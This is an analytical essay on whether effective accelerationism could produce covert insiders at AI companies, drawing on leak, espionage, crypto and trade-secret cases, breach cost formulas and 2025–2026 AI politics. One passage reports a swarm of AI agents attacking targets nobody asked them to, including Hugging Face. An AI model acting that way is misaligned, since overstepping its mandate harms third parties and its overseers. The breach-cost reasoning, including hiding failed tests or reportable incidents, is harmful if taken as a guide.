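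His superiors warned him twice, first about taking notes on intelligence and then about "deep dives" into material unrelated to his job, but he carried on. Shortly before his arrest he destroyed his devices, deleted his accounts and encouraged his online friends to delete theirs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. He pleaded guilty in March 2024 and was sentenced to 15 years that November. His lawyers said in a court filing, reported by The Boston Globe, that by then he had answered every question in a debriefing of nearly four hours. The Air Force also disciplined 15 members of his unit after an inquiry found that officials had failed to act on his suspicious behaviour.

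Prosecutors said that Jack Teixeira leaked Pentagon secrets to feed his ego and impress anonymous friends. His lawyers described a lonely young man with autism who had spent the pandemic in his room talking to people online. According to iNFOnews' *Prosecutors seek a 17-year prison term for Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira*, the lawyers argued that he wanted to educate his friends about world events and "needed someone to share the experience with". Each side had a reason for its version, since a vain leaker deserves a longer sentence than a naive one. But both said his friends were central to his motive, and neither suggested that he was working for a government or trying to change a policy.

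Teixeira's case weakens the argument that e/acc is harmless because its adherents are not serious. He kept up a secret breach for 15 months despite the risk of prison, and all he needed was a small audience whose opinion he cared about. An employee of an AI company could post confidential material to friends for the same reason, whether or not he had "e/acc" in his profile. The movement might still make such a leak slightly more likely if it gave him friends who would be impressed.

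### Taking a risk and enduring what follows

A person can be willing to take a risk without being prepared for the result. Suppose someone expects a ten-year sentence if caught and puts the chance of being caught at 5 percent. The expected sentence is half a year, which a young man excited by his friends' admiration may barely consider. If he is arrested, he faces ten years and has to decide again, usually alone, whether the cause is worth it.

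All five men took the first risk, but only Hammond accepted further punishment for the cause when he could have avoided it. We can infer little from a guilty plea alone, because Hammond pleaded guilty too. But he refused to answer questions even though he lost months of freedom by refusing, whereas Monsegur informed on his friends, Justus confessed and Teixeira answered everything. Carrillo never got a comparable offer, as far as the public record shows. Five notorious cases cannot establish a rate, but they suggest that more people take the risk than will endure the consequences.

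The difference would matter to anyone who wanted secret help from such people. An agent who talks as soon as the police arrive can expose everyone he has worked with, as Monsegur did. The difference matters less to an employer or a government trying to protect its secrets, because by then they have already been taken.

One way to tell conviction from the wish to impress friends is to ask whether the person would have acted if no friend could ever find out. Teixeira's leaks would have been pointless without readers. Hammond wanted the emails published, but he could have stayed anonymous forever and still got what he wanted. Someone who needs admiration has to tell someone, so he is likely to leak and would make a poor long-term spy, unless a flattering handler replaces the audience. The motives can also mix, since Hammond had admirers and Carrillo first looked for company.

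### What e/acc shares with these groups

| Feature | LulzSec and Anonymous | Boogaloo | Teixeira's chat group | E/acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-jokes and pseudonyms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sense of persecution | Yes, over WikiLeaks | Yes, by the government | No clear sign | Some |
| Small closed circle | Yes | Some private groups | Yes | The founders at first; otherwise unknown |
| Taste for breaking the law | Yes | Yes | No clear sign, apart from the leaks | Little |
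| Event that seemed to call for action | Payment companies cut off WikiLeaks | Protests and lockdowns of 2020 | War in Ukraine | Altman's dismissal from OpenAI |

The founders sometimes talk as if they are under attack. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that powerful people now knew "where to apply pressure to silence me or maybe the community", and he called the exposure of anonymous critics a way to suppress speech. He described his opponents' ideas as a "mind virus" and suspected that calls to slow down served America's adversaries. But he also said that executives at AI companies cared what his community thought of them. Hammond had been to prison before he joined Anonymous, while the worst Verdon had faced was a magazine article. Well-known investors also support Verdon's movement, which makes it hard for its members to feel hunted for long.

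LulzSec's members enjoyed breaking in, but e/acc has no equivalent pleasure, and its adherents have shown less taste for breaking the law. One of their memes borrows "COME AND TAKE IT", a slogan of American gun owners who dare the government to disarm them, and Beff Jezos's first posts included an invitation to "unleash the beast, or get out of the way". But to change the world, Verdon recommends founding a profitable company over pressuring politicians or starting a charity. The nearest thing to an outlaw tradition is in cryptocurrency, where prosecutors have charged developers over software, but those developers had published their code openly.

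Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023 was an emergency for the movement. Verdon said that "we almost lost OpenAI to this ideology", meaning the fear of AI. If e/acc had contained many people ready to act in secret, that week would have been a natural time for them to do it, with the company in chaos and most of its staff threatening to leave. Adherents posted a great deal, and there is no public sign that any of them did more. It was a short test, though, because the crisis ended in five days, and the people who wanted Altman back were winning for most of that time.

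Outsiders know least about small closed circles. Opponents and reporters can follow what e/acc does in public, and Verdon says he encourages people to break away and start their own versions, which a conspiracy would not do. But engineers in San Francisco also talk in private group chats that nobody outside has counted or read. LulzSec's core and Teixeira's audience were both small groups of this kind. An adherent with access to secrets could win a great deal of admiration in such a chat by showing his friends something nobody else had seen, and he could want that admiration without holding any belief about the will of the universe.

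## What investors, founders and engineers stand to lose

An engineer who shows friends a secret to win their admiration risks a salary and often a large holding of shares. Many adherents of e/acc earn their living from the technology the movement wants to speed up, so they would profit from its success but could be ruined by a criminal conviction. The argument that e/acc could produce people who serve it covertly assumes that their financial interests wouldn't deter them. Those interests do deter most adherents who have access to secrets, but they deter some less than others, and in a few cases they can push people towards breaking the law.

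### Endorsements and investors

Investors adopted e/acc after others had invented it. Marc Andreessen named Beff Jezos one of the "patron saints of techno-optimism" in October 2023, fifteen months after e/acc's founders published their *Notes*. 404 Media describes Andreessen as formalising a position that technology executives and Twitter jokers already held.

Investors lost nothing by most of their endorsements. Andreessen and Garry Tan added the label to their X profiles. Joe Lonsdale, another investor, called e/acc "an important movement" in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* and had its founder on his podcast. The movement also attracted people its more respectable supporters might not have wanted. A Business Insider article quoted in Language Log's *Effective X* (2023) listed Martin Shkreli, a convicted fraudster, alongside Andreessen.

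Tan went further and invested in Extropic, Guillaume Verdon's chip company. BetaKit's *Founded by Alphabet alums, Canadian-led AI hardware startup Extropic* lists eight firms and eight individuals who backed its first $14.1 million, led by Kindred Ventures. The individuals included Tobias Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, and two founders of Cohere, which builds language models and would gain from cheaper chips. Neither Andreessen nor his firm is on the list. The investment averages less than $900,000 per backer, which is ordinary for people who expect most young companies to fail, so it is little evidence of what any of them thinks of effective accelerationism's ideas about the will of the universe.

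### Extropic since 2023

To produce a word or an image, a generative model calculates a set of probabilities and then picks an outcome at random in proportion to them. Ordinary chips use a lot of energy on the calculation. Extropic wants to use electrical noise to make the random pick in the hardware itself, with circuits whose voltage moves randomly between two states.

An early Extropic prototype, covered in Tom's Hardware's *AI startup Extropic emerges from stealth with superconducting processors*, used superconductors. The company later moved to ordinary transistors. Its *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025) presented a development kit and claimed that Extropic's chips could be 10,000 times as energy-efficient as today's graphics processors, a figure that came from simulations on small test problems. IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026)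 called the work basic research and expected a commercial chip to be years away. In September 2026 Extropic claimed an efficiency gain of more than 100 times for models closer to those people use now. That claim also rested partly on estimates. The company published the weights of one of these models in *Z1T* (2026).

Extropic's largest prospective backer is now the American government. On 29 July the company announced a letter of intent with the Commerce Department for up to $75 million, more than five times its first round (Extropic, 2026). The letter is not binding, and the money depends on a final agreement and technical milestones. NIST (2026), the department's standards institute, made a minority, non-controlling government stake a condition of the funds. Verdon, who had founded a movement suspicious of control from the top, said the company was proud to partner with the Trump administration.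 Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* described his company as working to keep artificial general intelligence out of the control of any single corporation or government. A small stake without control does not contradict that aim, but if there were a scandal over stolen secrets, he could now lose federal funding as well as his private investors.

The persona's benefit to the company is harder to establish, and no published figure shows how many employees or investors came through Beff Jezos. Verdon wrote the *Notes* at about the time he founded Extropic, but he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that nothing in public connected the two before Forbes exposed him. Until then, the account could not openly attract staff or investors to the company. Afterwards it clearly brought publicity. Interviewers who invited him to talk about e/acc also introduced his chips, and few hardware start-ups of that size get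 such attention. Yet when Extropic appealed for new staff in 2025, it asked for circuit designers and specialists in probabilistic machine learning and did not mention the movement.

### Interest and belief

Citation Needed argues bluntly that e/acc is a business interest presented as philosophy. Its writer asks where to find the billionaires who adopted one of Silicon Valley's "effective" philosophies and then decided their own fortunes were indefensible. She argues that these philosophies suit wealthy people who want to justify choices they have already made. The facts fit her argument well enough. Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI and other AI companies, and light regulation would probably raise their value. Verdon sells AI hardware. *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he defended billionaires by likening their wealth to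 "proof-of-stake voting", the system in which people who hold more of a cryptocurrency have more say in running it. He has an obvious reason to find that idea attractive, because he needs rich investors.

The question about billionaires does less damage to e/acc than to effective altruism. Effective altruists say people should give money away, so one who owns a mansion has to explain it. The e/acc founders think markets direct money to those who use it well, so a believer who grows rich and reinvests is following the doctrine, which critics can call convenient but not hypocritical.

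Some facts are also hard to explain by self-interest alone. Extropic's business depends on a shortage of electricity, because cheap power would make efficient chips less valuable, yet e/acc supporters want far more power plants. Many of the supporters The New Atlantis describes did not work on AI, and the magazine attributes their enthusiasm to years of public hostility to the technology industry. Verdon left a secure job at Google and spent his own money before he had a following. He also stood to gain if Extropic succeeded, so his gamble shows that he believed in the company but only suggests that he believed in e/acc.

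Most of the backers probably do believe in effective accelerationism. People can easily and sincerely believe in what profits them. But their investments cannot show whether they would keep believing in it if they stood to lose by it, as covert service would require.

### What a breach would cost an engineer

The cost of a secret breach depends on what the person has to lose and on the chance of being caught. A simple formula gives the expected cost:

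C = p × (S + T × (w + v) + R + F)

- p is the chance of being caught.
- S is the value of unvested shares, which the employee forfeits on dismissal.
- T is the prison sentence in years.
- w is the pay lost for each year in prison.
- v is what the person would pay to avoid a year in prison, apart from lost earnings.
- R is the reduction in earnings after release.
- F is the cost of lawyers.

The table applies it to two imaginary engineers. Every number in it is assumed, including a four-year sentence, and it ignores inflation and interest.

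| Assumed loss if caught | Engineer with shares | Engineer without shares |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares | $2.0 million | none |
| Pay lost over four years | $1.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Avoiding prison itself, four years at $0.5 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Lower earnings for ten years afterwards | $2.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Lawyers | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| **Total** | **$8.0 million** | **$3.5 million** |
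| Expected cost at a 5% chance of being caught | $0.4 million | $0.2 million |
| Expected cost at 20% | $1.6 million | $0.7 million |
| Expected cost at 50% | $4.0 million | $1.8 million |

The formula overstates the cost because not everyone who is caught goes to prison. If half of those caught lost only their shares and reputation, the first engineer's expected cost with a 20 percent chance of being caught would fall from $1.6 million to $1.2 million. But the formula understates the cost of covert service, which goes on for years. Someone with a 20 percent chance of being caught each year has only about a one in three chance of lasting five years. That raises the expected cost to about $5.4 million, or somewhat less if some shares vest in the meantime.

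An engineer with enough conviction might still accept these losses. The engineer without shares has less than half as much to lose, so a junior employee or a contractor is more likely to commit a breach than a well-paid researcher with the same beliefs and access. Wealth deters a breach only when the breach endangers it. A founder who has already sold $100 million of shares could lose a $2 million holding and hardly notice, though he would still fear prison.

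Employees who own shares can also lose money from a breach without being caught. If a leak of the company's model cut its value by 5 percent, the first engineer would lose $100,000 on $2 million of shares even if the police never found out who was responsible. If he instead hid a failed test so that a product came out on time, and the share price rose by 10 percent, he would gain $200,000 and could also tell himself that he was saving lives. Material interest therefore discourages adherents from betraying their companies much more than it discourages them from breaking rules to help them.

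### Causes that pay

The expected cost of a secret breach matters less than whether it would help the cause more than lawful work. An adherent prepared to lose $1.6 million for the cause could spend the money instead. At the salary assumed above, it would pay four engineers to work on an open-weights model for a year. Most breaches seem unlikely to do more for the cause than that.

An adherent of effective accelerationism could think it worth years in prison to steal the weights of a leading model, even though companies publish the weights of other models legally. A laboratory may spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing a leading model, and no employee could afford to pay for another. The theft would add the difference in capability between the stolen model and the best free one, for as long as that difference lasts.

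An e/acc adherent who trains models or designs chips is paid for work that advances the cause. By contrast, a Communist in a 1930s bank or ministry did nothing for the revolution by doing his job well, so secret work offered him a way to serve it that his career could not. Researchers who want AI to slow down have sometimes had to give up shares to act on their beliefs.

This reason weakens when the job stops serving the cause. An engineer whose company shelves his project, or dismisses him before his shares vest, loses his lawful way of contributing and has a grievance. He might also keep his access for a few weeks. Disgruntlement was the main motive of 27 of the 209 Americans in Herbig's espionage study, and a disappointed adherent would have that motive in addition to his belief in the doctrine.

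### The Cambridge spies

Comfortable people have taken great risks in secret for a cause. In the 1930s Soviet intelligence recruited Kim Philby, Guy Burgess, Donald Maclean, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross, all of whom had studied at Cambridge. Most came from well-connected families, and Maclean's father had been a cabinet minister. They entered the Foreign Office, the intelligence services and the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, and passed thousands of documents to Moscow. Philby rose to lead the section of British intelligence that worked against the Soviet Union. They spied mainly because they believed in communism and saw it as the strongest opponent of fascism.

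An estimate of what the Cambridge Five stood to lose by spying for the Soviet Union would have favored refusing. They had careers, friends and reputations to lose, and other Soviet agents in Britain went to prison for long terms. George Blake, an intelligence officer, was sentenced to 42 years in 1961. None of the five was tried for spying. Burgess and Maclean fled to Moscow in 1951, and Philby followed in 1963. Blunt and Cairncross confessed, Blunt in 1964 in return for immunity. Blunt lost his knighthood when the government exposed him in 1979.

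The Cambridge spies show that comfort does not always prevent covert service, but their example is a weaker objection to the claim about interest. Their comfort came from the society they wanted to replace, so their lawful careers did nothing for communism. They had also chosen sides before they had careers to protect. Philby gained his access after his Soviet recruiter told him to drop his left-wing friends and find useful work. An e/acc engineer generally acquires the access, the shares and the beliefs in the same few years, and all three give him reasons to stay within the law.

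A young adherent could take a job at an AI laboratory in order to betray it, as Kim Philby did when he joined British intelligence. He would have little equity to lose at first, but he would need to believe that the laboratory was an enemy of progress. E/acc adherents are mostly angry at regulators and advocates of caution, not at the companies that build the models, though a laboratory known for caution might be an exception.

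### Technologists who went to prison

Cryptocurrency provides cases closer to e/acc, because its pioneers included many programmers who distrusted governments and thought code could limit government power. American prosecutors have charged several of them.

| Person | Charges | Outcome | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross Ulbricht | Running a drug-trafficking enterprise, and conspiracies to launder money, hack computers and sell false documents | Convicted in 2015; life without parole | President Trump pardoned him in January 2025 |
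| Virgil Griffith | Conspiracy to break sanctions on North Korea | Pleaded guilty in 2021; 63 months, which a judge later cut to 56 | Left prison for a halfway house in April 2025 |
| Roman Storm | Conspiracies to launder money, break sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business | Convicted in August 2025 of the unlicensed-business charge; the jury could not agree on the others | In early 2026 he was contesting the conviction while prosecutors sought a second trial on the undecided charges |
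| Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill (Samourai Wallet) | Conspiracies to launder money and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business | Pleaded guilty in 2025 to the unlicensed-business charge; five years and four years | Rodriguez entered prison in December 2025, the month President Trump said he would look at a pardon |

Ulbricht comes closest to covert service. From 2011 to 2013 he ran Silk Road, a hidden website where people bought drugs with bitcoin, under the name Dread Pirate Roberts. He wrote essays for its users about freedom from the state, and wanted to show that people could trade without coercion. He kept his role secret, knowing that he could go to prison. But prosecutors calculated that he also earned about $13 million in commission, and they produced messages in which he appeared to pay for murders, none of which took place. The federal court in New York that convicted him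 did not try him on a murder charge.

Ross Ulbricht's case complicates the view that material interest keeps believers within the law. Silk Road was illegal, but it served his politics and made him rich, so both money and conviction gave him reason to break the law. A search for similar behaviour among e/acc adherents should focus on crimes that would also make them money, though it may not be possible to separate the motives afterwards.

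Griffith worked for the foundation that supports Ethereum. In April 2019 he spoke about cryptocurrency at a conference in Pyongyang, although the State Department had refused him permission to travel. He admitted conspiring to help North Korea evade sanctions, a serious breach for the benefit of a foreign state. He made little secret of the trip, posting a picture of his visa online and speaking voluntarily to the FBI after he came home. This looks more like the behaviour of someone who believed the rules should not apply to an interesting technical talk than that of a covert agent.

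Storm and the Samourai developers are a different case. Storm helped create Tornado Cash, software that pools deposits of cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot match a withdrawal with its source. Samourai Wallet did something similar for bitcoin. The developers of both published their code and advertised it. Much of the legal argument was over whether people who write such software, but never take custody of the money, are running a money-transmitting business. In 2019 the Treasury's financial-crime bureau had published guidance that supplying anonymising software did not by itself make someone a money transmitter.

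Prosecutors answered that the developers knew criminals used their services and profited anyway. They said more than $1 billion of criminal money had passed through Tornado Cash, some of it stolen by North Korean hackers, and that Hill had promoted Samourai on a darknet forum. These facts make the developers less innocent, but they don't make them covert agents. The developers sold a public product, and the dispute was over what the law required of them. They took the legal risk of building that product, and increased it by being willing to ignore who was using it.

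E/acc adherents could easily face legal risk without having to lie to an employer for years. If a government restricted open weights, some would probably keep publishing them under their own names, argue that the law did not apply, and go to court with the backing of lawyers and investors. The pardon for Ulbricht might make them bolder, because it suggests that a sufficiently popular defendant can escape a sentence.

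### Trade secrets

AI companies lose secrets to their own employees, and the best-known defendants expected to profit. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. Meanwhile he was negotiating a senior post at one Chinese start-up and founding another. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied its files after selling about $7 million of its shares and accepting a job at OpenAI. If the allegation is true, the shares did not deter him because he had already sold them.

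Anthony Levandowski worked on self-driving cars at Google and downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to found a company, which Uber soon bought. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft in 2020 and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it. Levandowski had also founded a church, Way of the Future, devoted to worshipping a godhead based on AI. His beliefs were close to e/acc's view that machines should succeed us, but the files he took were for a business in self-driving lorries and cars.

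The charges are a poor guide to motive, though. The American law on trade-secret theft requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically. Stealing for a foreign government is a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of 15 years instead of ten. Neither offence separates out people who steal because they think everyone should have the technology. If an adherent took a model's weights and published them, prosecutors would probably argue that he meant rival companies to benefit, and a conviction would look much like Levandowski's.

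## Political allies and the need for secrecy

An adherent who stole a model's weights to publish them would have to believe that lawful methods could not get the technology released. That belief has been hard to defend for most of the time since 2024, because people who share the movement's aims have worked in the White House and the federal government has adopted much of what adherents want. Adherents' political position weakened in the autumn of 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace and voters turned against the industry. But no American law yet limits how fast a company may train more powerful models, and until one does, adherents have little to gain from secrecy.

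### From nonpartisan to Republican

E/acc was not aligned with a party at first, and the investors who adopted the label also claimed to be neutral. In December 2023 Ben Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's partner at Andreessen Horowitz, described the firm as "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would back any candidate who was optimistic about technology.

In July 2024 both men endorsed Donald Trump. They objected to President Biden's treatment of cryptocurrency, his proposed tax on unrealised gains and his 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. Andreessen later said officials had told him that spring that a few large companies would build AI under government control, and had reminded him that the state classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War. Biden's advisers rejected that description of their policy. If Andreessen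 believed what he says he heard, he expected the government to do almost exactly what e/acc supporters fear most. He responded by switching candidates and giving money, a way of gaining influence that a junior engineer with the same fear could not afford.

Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, invoked "effective accelerationism" in a post about the election result. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. He chose the investor David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as a senior policy adviser on AI. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In its action plan that July, the administration promised faster permits for data centres and encouraged open weights. Few of these officials used the e/acc label, but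 they gave its adherents most of what they had asked for without anyone having to break the law.

### The fight over state laws

The alliance failed to eliminate state regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress. According to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, the administration was still pushing for a single federal framework during the 2026 primaries.

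Meanwhile, states kept passing AI laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither limits how much computing power a company may use or how soon it may train its next model.

Freedom from state laws is the aim that the movement has most clearly failed to achieve through open politics. Stealing model weights would not help, because the laws would still be in force. But an engineer or manager could commit a smaller crime by hiding an incident that the company has a duty to report, and justify it to himself by dismissing the requirement as a decel's rule.

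### The super PAC and the midterms

In August 2025, AI investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its main donors were Andreessen, Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Joe Lonsdale, who had called e/acc an important movement, also gave money. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) describes a network with one affiliate for Democrats, another for Republicans and a non-profit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors.

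The two-party structure partly preserved the old claim to neutrality, but the donors' own giving favored Republicans. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle and the Brockmans gave $50 million, in both cases mostly to Republicans.

A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports on its fundraising, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares how the two sides did in November.

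| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal rules that override the states' | Stricter oversight |
| Raised | $125 million in 2025 | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future had less influence than its 41 winning candidates suggest. Many were in safe seats and had little record on AI. HR NEWS cites an analysis by The Intercept that found only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. The group's biggest success came in June, when it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, the architect of New York's law, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Its biggest failure was in South Carolina, where it and a linked committee spent about $4.8 million supporting the Republican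 senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

Defeating Bores also lost the group future donations. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Staff at a leading AI laboratory have the access that would matter most to a covert act, and many of them objected to their own president's lawful donation to an accelerationist cause. They may have objected more to the choice of target than to the cause.

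The group's spending did not secure reliable allies either. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI rules. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice. Exit polls ask people to pick from a list of issues, which probably inflates that figure.

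Even so, the group intends to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Its backers raised money for the next contest after losing this one, as lobbies do when they expect to keep their influence.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping build their successors. He was also alarmed that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-level access, that companies in democracies agree on limits with their governments' help, and that the United States seek coordination with China.

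Amodei accepts much of what accelerationists believe about the benefits of AI. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He therefore has a strong personal reason to call delay a form of murder, as Andreessen did. He still wants to slow down because he also considers the deaths AI might cause.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said they agreed that the pace should slow. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent evaluators but added that "a handful of entities" must not control the technology. Such concentrated control is also Guillaume Verdon's main worry. But Trump rejected the proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally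 Discovered the Hardest Test*, and China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".

The best-documented objections on the accelerationist side came from its political allies. Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. When the hosts of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed his reply, they debated whether product liability law could serve the same purpose, and how many cancer cures would be lost to an 18-month pause. Verdon had made a similar case for liability on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023. If AI could prevent one death in a hundred, about 900,000 people would die because of an 18-month delay, so someone who believed this could find the matter urgent.

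Others attacked the people giving the warnings. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, described Twitter threads that "exposed" former AI employees and claims that AI safety was a paid-for "psyop", and argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting them. The newsletter thezvi, whose writer worries about AI risk, described effective altruists as the main target of the same campaign. Johnston and the newsletter's writer both oppose the people they describe, though Johnston concedes that the safety side also has well-funded groups. If his account is right, some accelerationists were hiding who was behind a message, which is secretive but is ordinary political campaigning and rarely a crime.

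A few people drew the opposite conclusion from accelerationist premises. Rao (2026) summed up his view in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Anyone who accepts this has no reason to sabotage a slowdown, because they expect it to bring advanced AI sooner.

### The accord, the "Super Intelligence Force" and the request for a law

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Five days later, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. His job includes planning responses to "SI-enabled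 threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Thezvi called the appointment "a great relief", which suggests that Clayton is not an accelerationist, or at least that people who fear AI expected someone worse.

The Justice Department followed on 5 November with a task force of its own. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force will protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. An adherent who passed secrets to a foreign government could therefore expect even a friendly administration to prosecute him.

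On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked Congress for a federal law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors without human help. He still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Meanwhile, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January and stopped the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on later ones, and is moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior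 capabilities leads, to safety and security work.

An accelerationist at Anthropic now works for something of a decel, but he can still leave. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest gains in its Gemini models, and an engineer who wants to work at full speed can apply there. Unlike one company's voluntary slowdown, a law that covered every company in the country would remove that option.

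### What a secret is worth to a movement with friends

How much a secret breach would help a cause depends on what the cause could get without it:

gain = s × (1 − q) × V − p × H

- V is the value of the goal to the cause.
- q is the chance that lawful politics achieves the goal anyway.
- s is the chance that the secret act achieves it if politics does not.
- p is the chance of exposure.
- H is the harm that exposure would do to the cause, through lost allies and harsher laws.

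Suppose the cause's success is worth 100 (V), a secret act has a 50 percent chance of rescuing the cause if it would otherwise fail (s), and the act has a 20 percent chance of being exposed (p), which would do the cause 20 units of harm (H). These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out what the agent personally would suffer. If friends in government give the cause a 90 percent chance of getting its way without the act, the act is worth 5 minus 4, or 1. If a new law cuts that chance to 10 percent, the act is worth 45 minus 4, or 41. A movement with powerful friends also has more to lose from a scandal. If H is 30 when the cause has those friends, the act is worth minus 1, and a loyal adherent should refuse for the sake of the cause.

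For most of e/acc's aims, q is still high, mainly because it is easier to stop a law in Congress than to pass one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block them. If a bill passes, the president can veto it, and 34 senators can uphold the veto. After the midterms, a spokesman for Leading the Future reminded its opponents of the 60-vote requirement. The new Democratic majorities make hearings and subpoenas much more likely, but they do not by themselves produce a law that Trump would sign. Still, q could fall quickly, because the Senate could abolish the 60-vote rule by a simple majority and a serious accident might change Trump's mind.

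The effect would depend on the law. An 18-month pause with a fixed end would delay an adherent's goal without destroying it, so V would be only the value of the time lost. Licensing could last indefinitely. Engineers at licensed companies could still work on AI lawfully, but small companies and people who publish open weights, who are closer to e/acc than the large laboratories are, might have no lawful way to continue. Amodei's speed limits would be narrower than either, since a researcher could keep improving models as long as AI systems did not do too much of the work.

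A binding law would also make a breach riskier. Companies would watch their staff more closely, penalties might be heavier, and some adherents who mock a voluntary promise would obey a statute. The effect on behaviour is therefore less certain than the effect on motive. Still, a ban would give adherents two things they now lack, a clear opponent and a loss with a specific date.

### The encryption dispute of the 1990s

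Technologists have faced a similar restriction before. In the early 1990s the American government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it without a licence could lead to ten years in prison. Many programmers believed that private communication was a right and that the government wanted to be able to read everyone's messages.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and peace activist in Colorado, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that encrypted email well enough that a government would struggle to read it. He hurried the release because a Senate bill urged makers of communications equipment to let the authorities obtain the plain text of messages. A friend distributed the first copies. The journalist Jim Warren later described the friend driving around the San Francisco Bay Area with a laptop, uploading PGP from a pay phone for a few minutes and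 then moving to another miles away, in case the government tried to stop him. Distributing the program inside the United States was legal, and the purpose was to give it to everyone, even though the friend's methods resembled covert work.

Copies of PGP soon reached other countries. Federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether Zimmermann had broken the export law, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, he gave interviews, testified to Congress and raised money for his defence. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed matter. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

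Others went to court or lobbied. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption method, and a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. Software companies, including Netscape, which Andreessen had co-founded, complained that the rules cost them foreign customers. Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys in the United States but only 40-bit keys in the export version. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to find one by trying values on idle computers. The government relaxed most of the export rules in January 2000.

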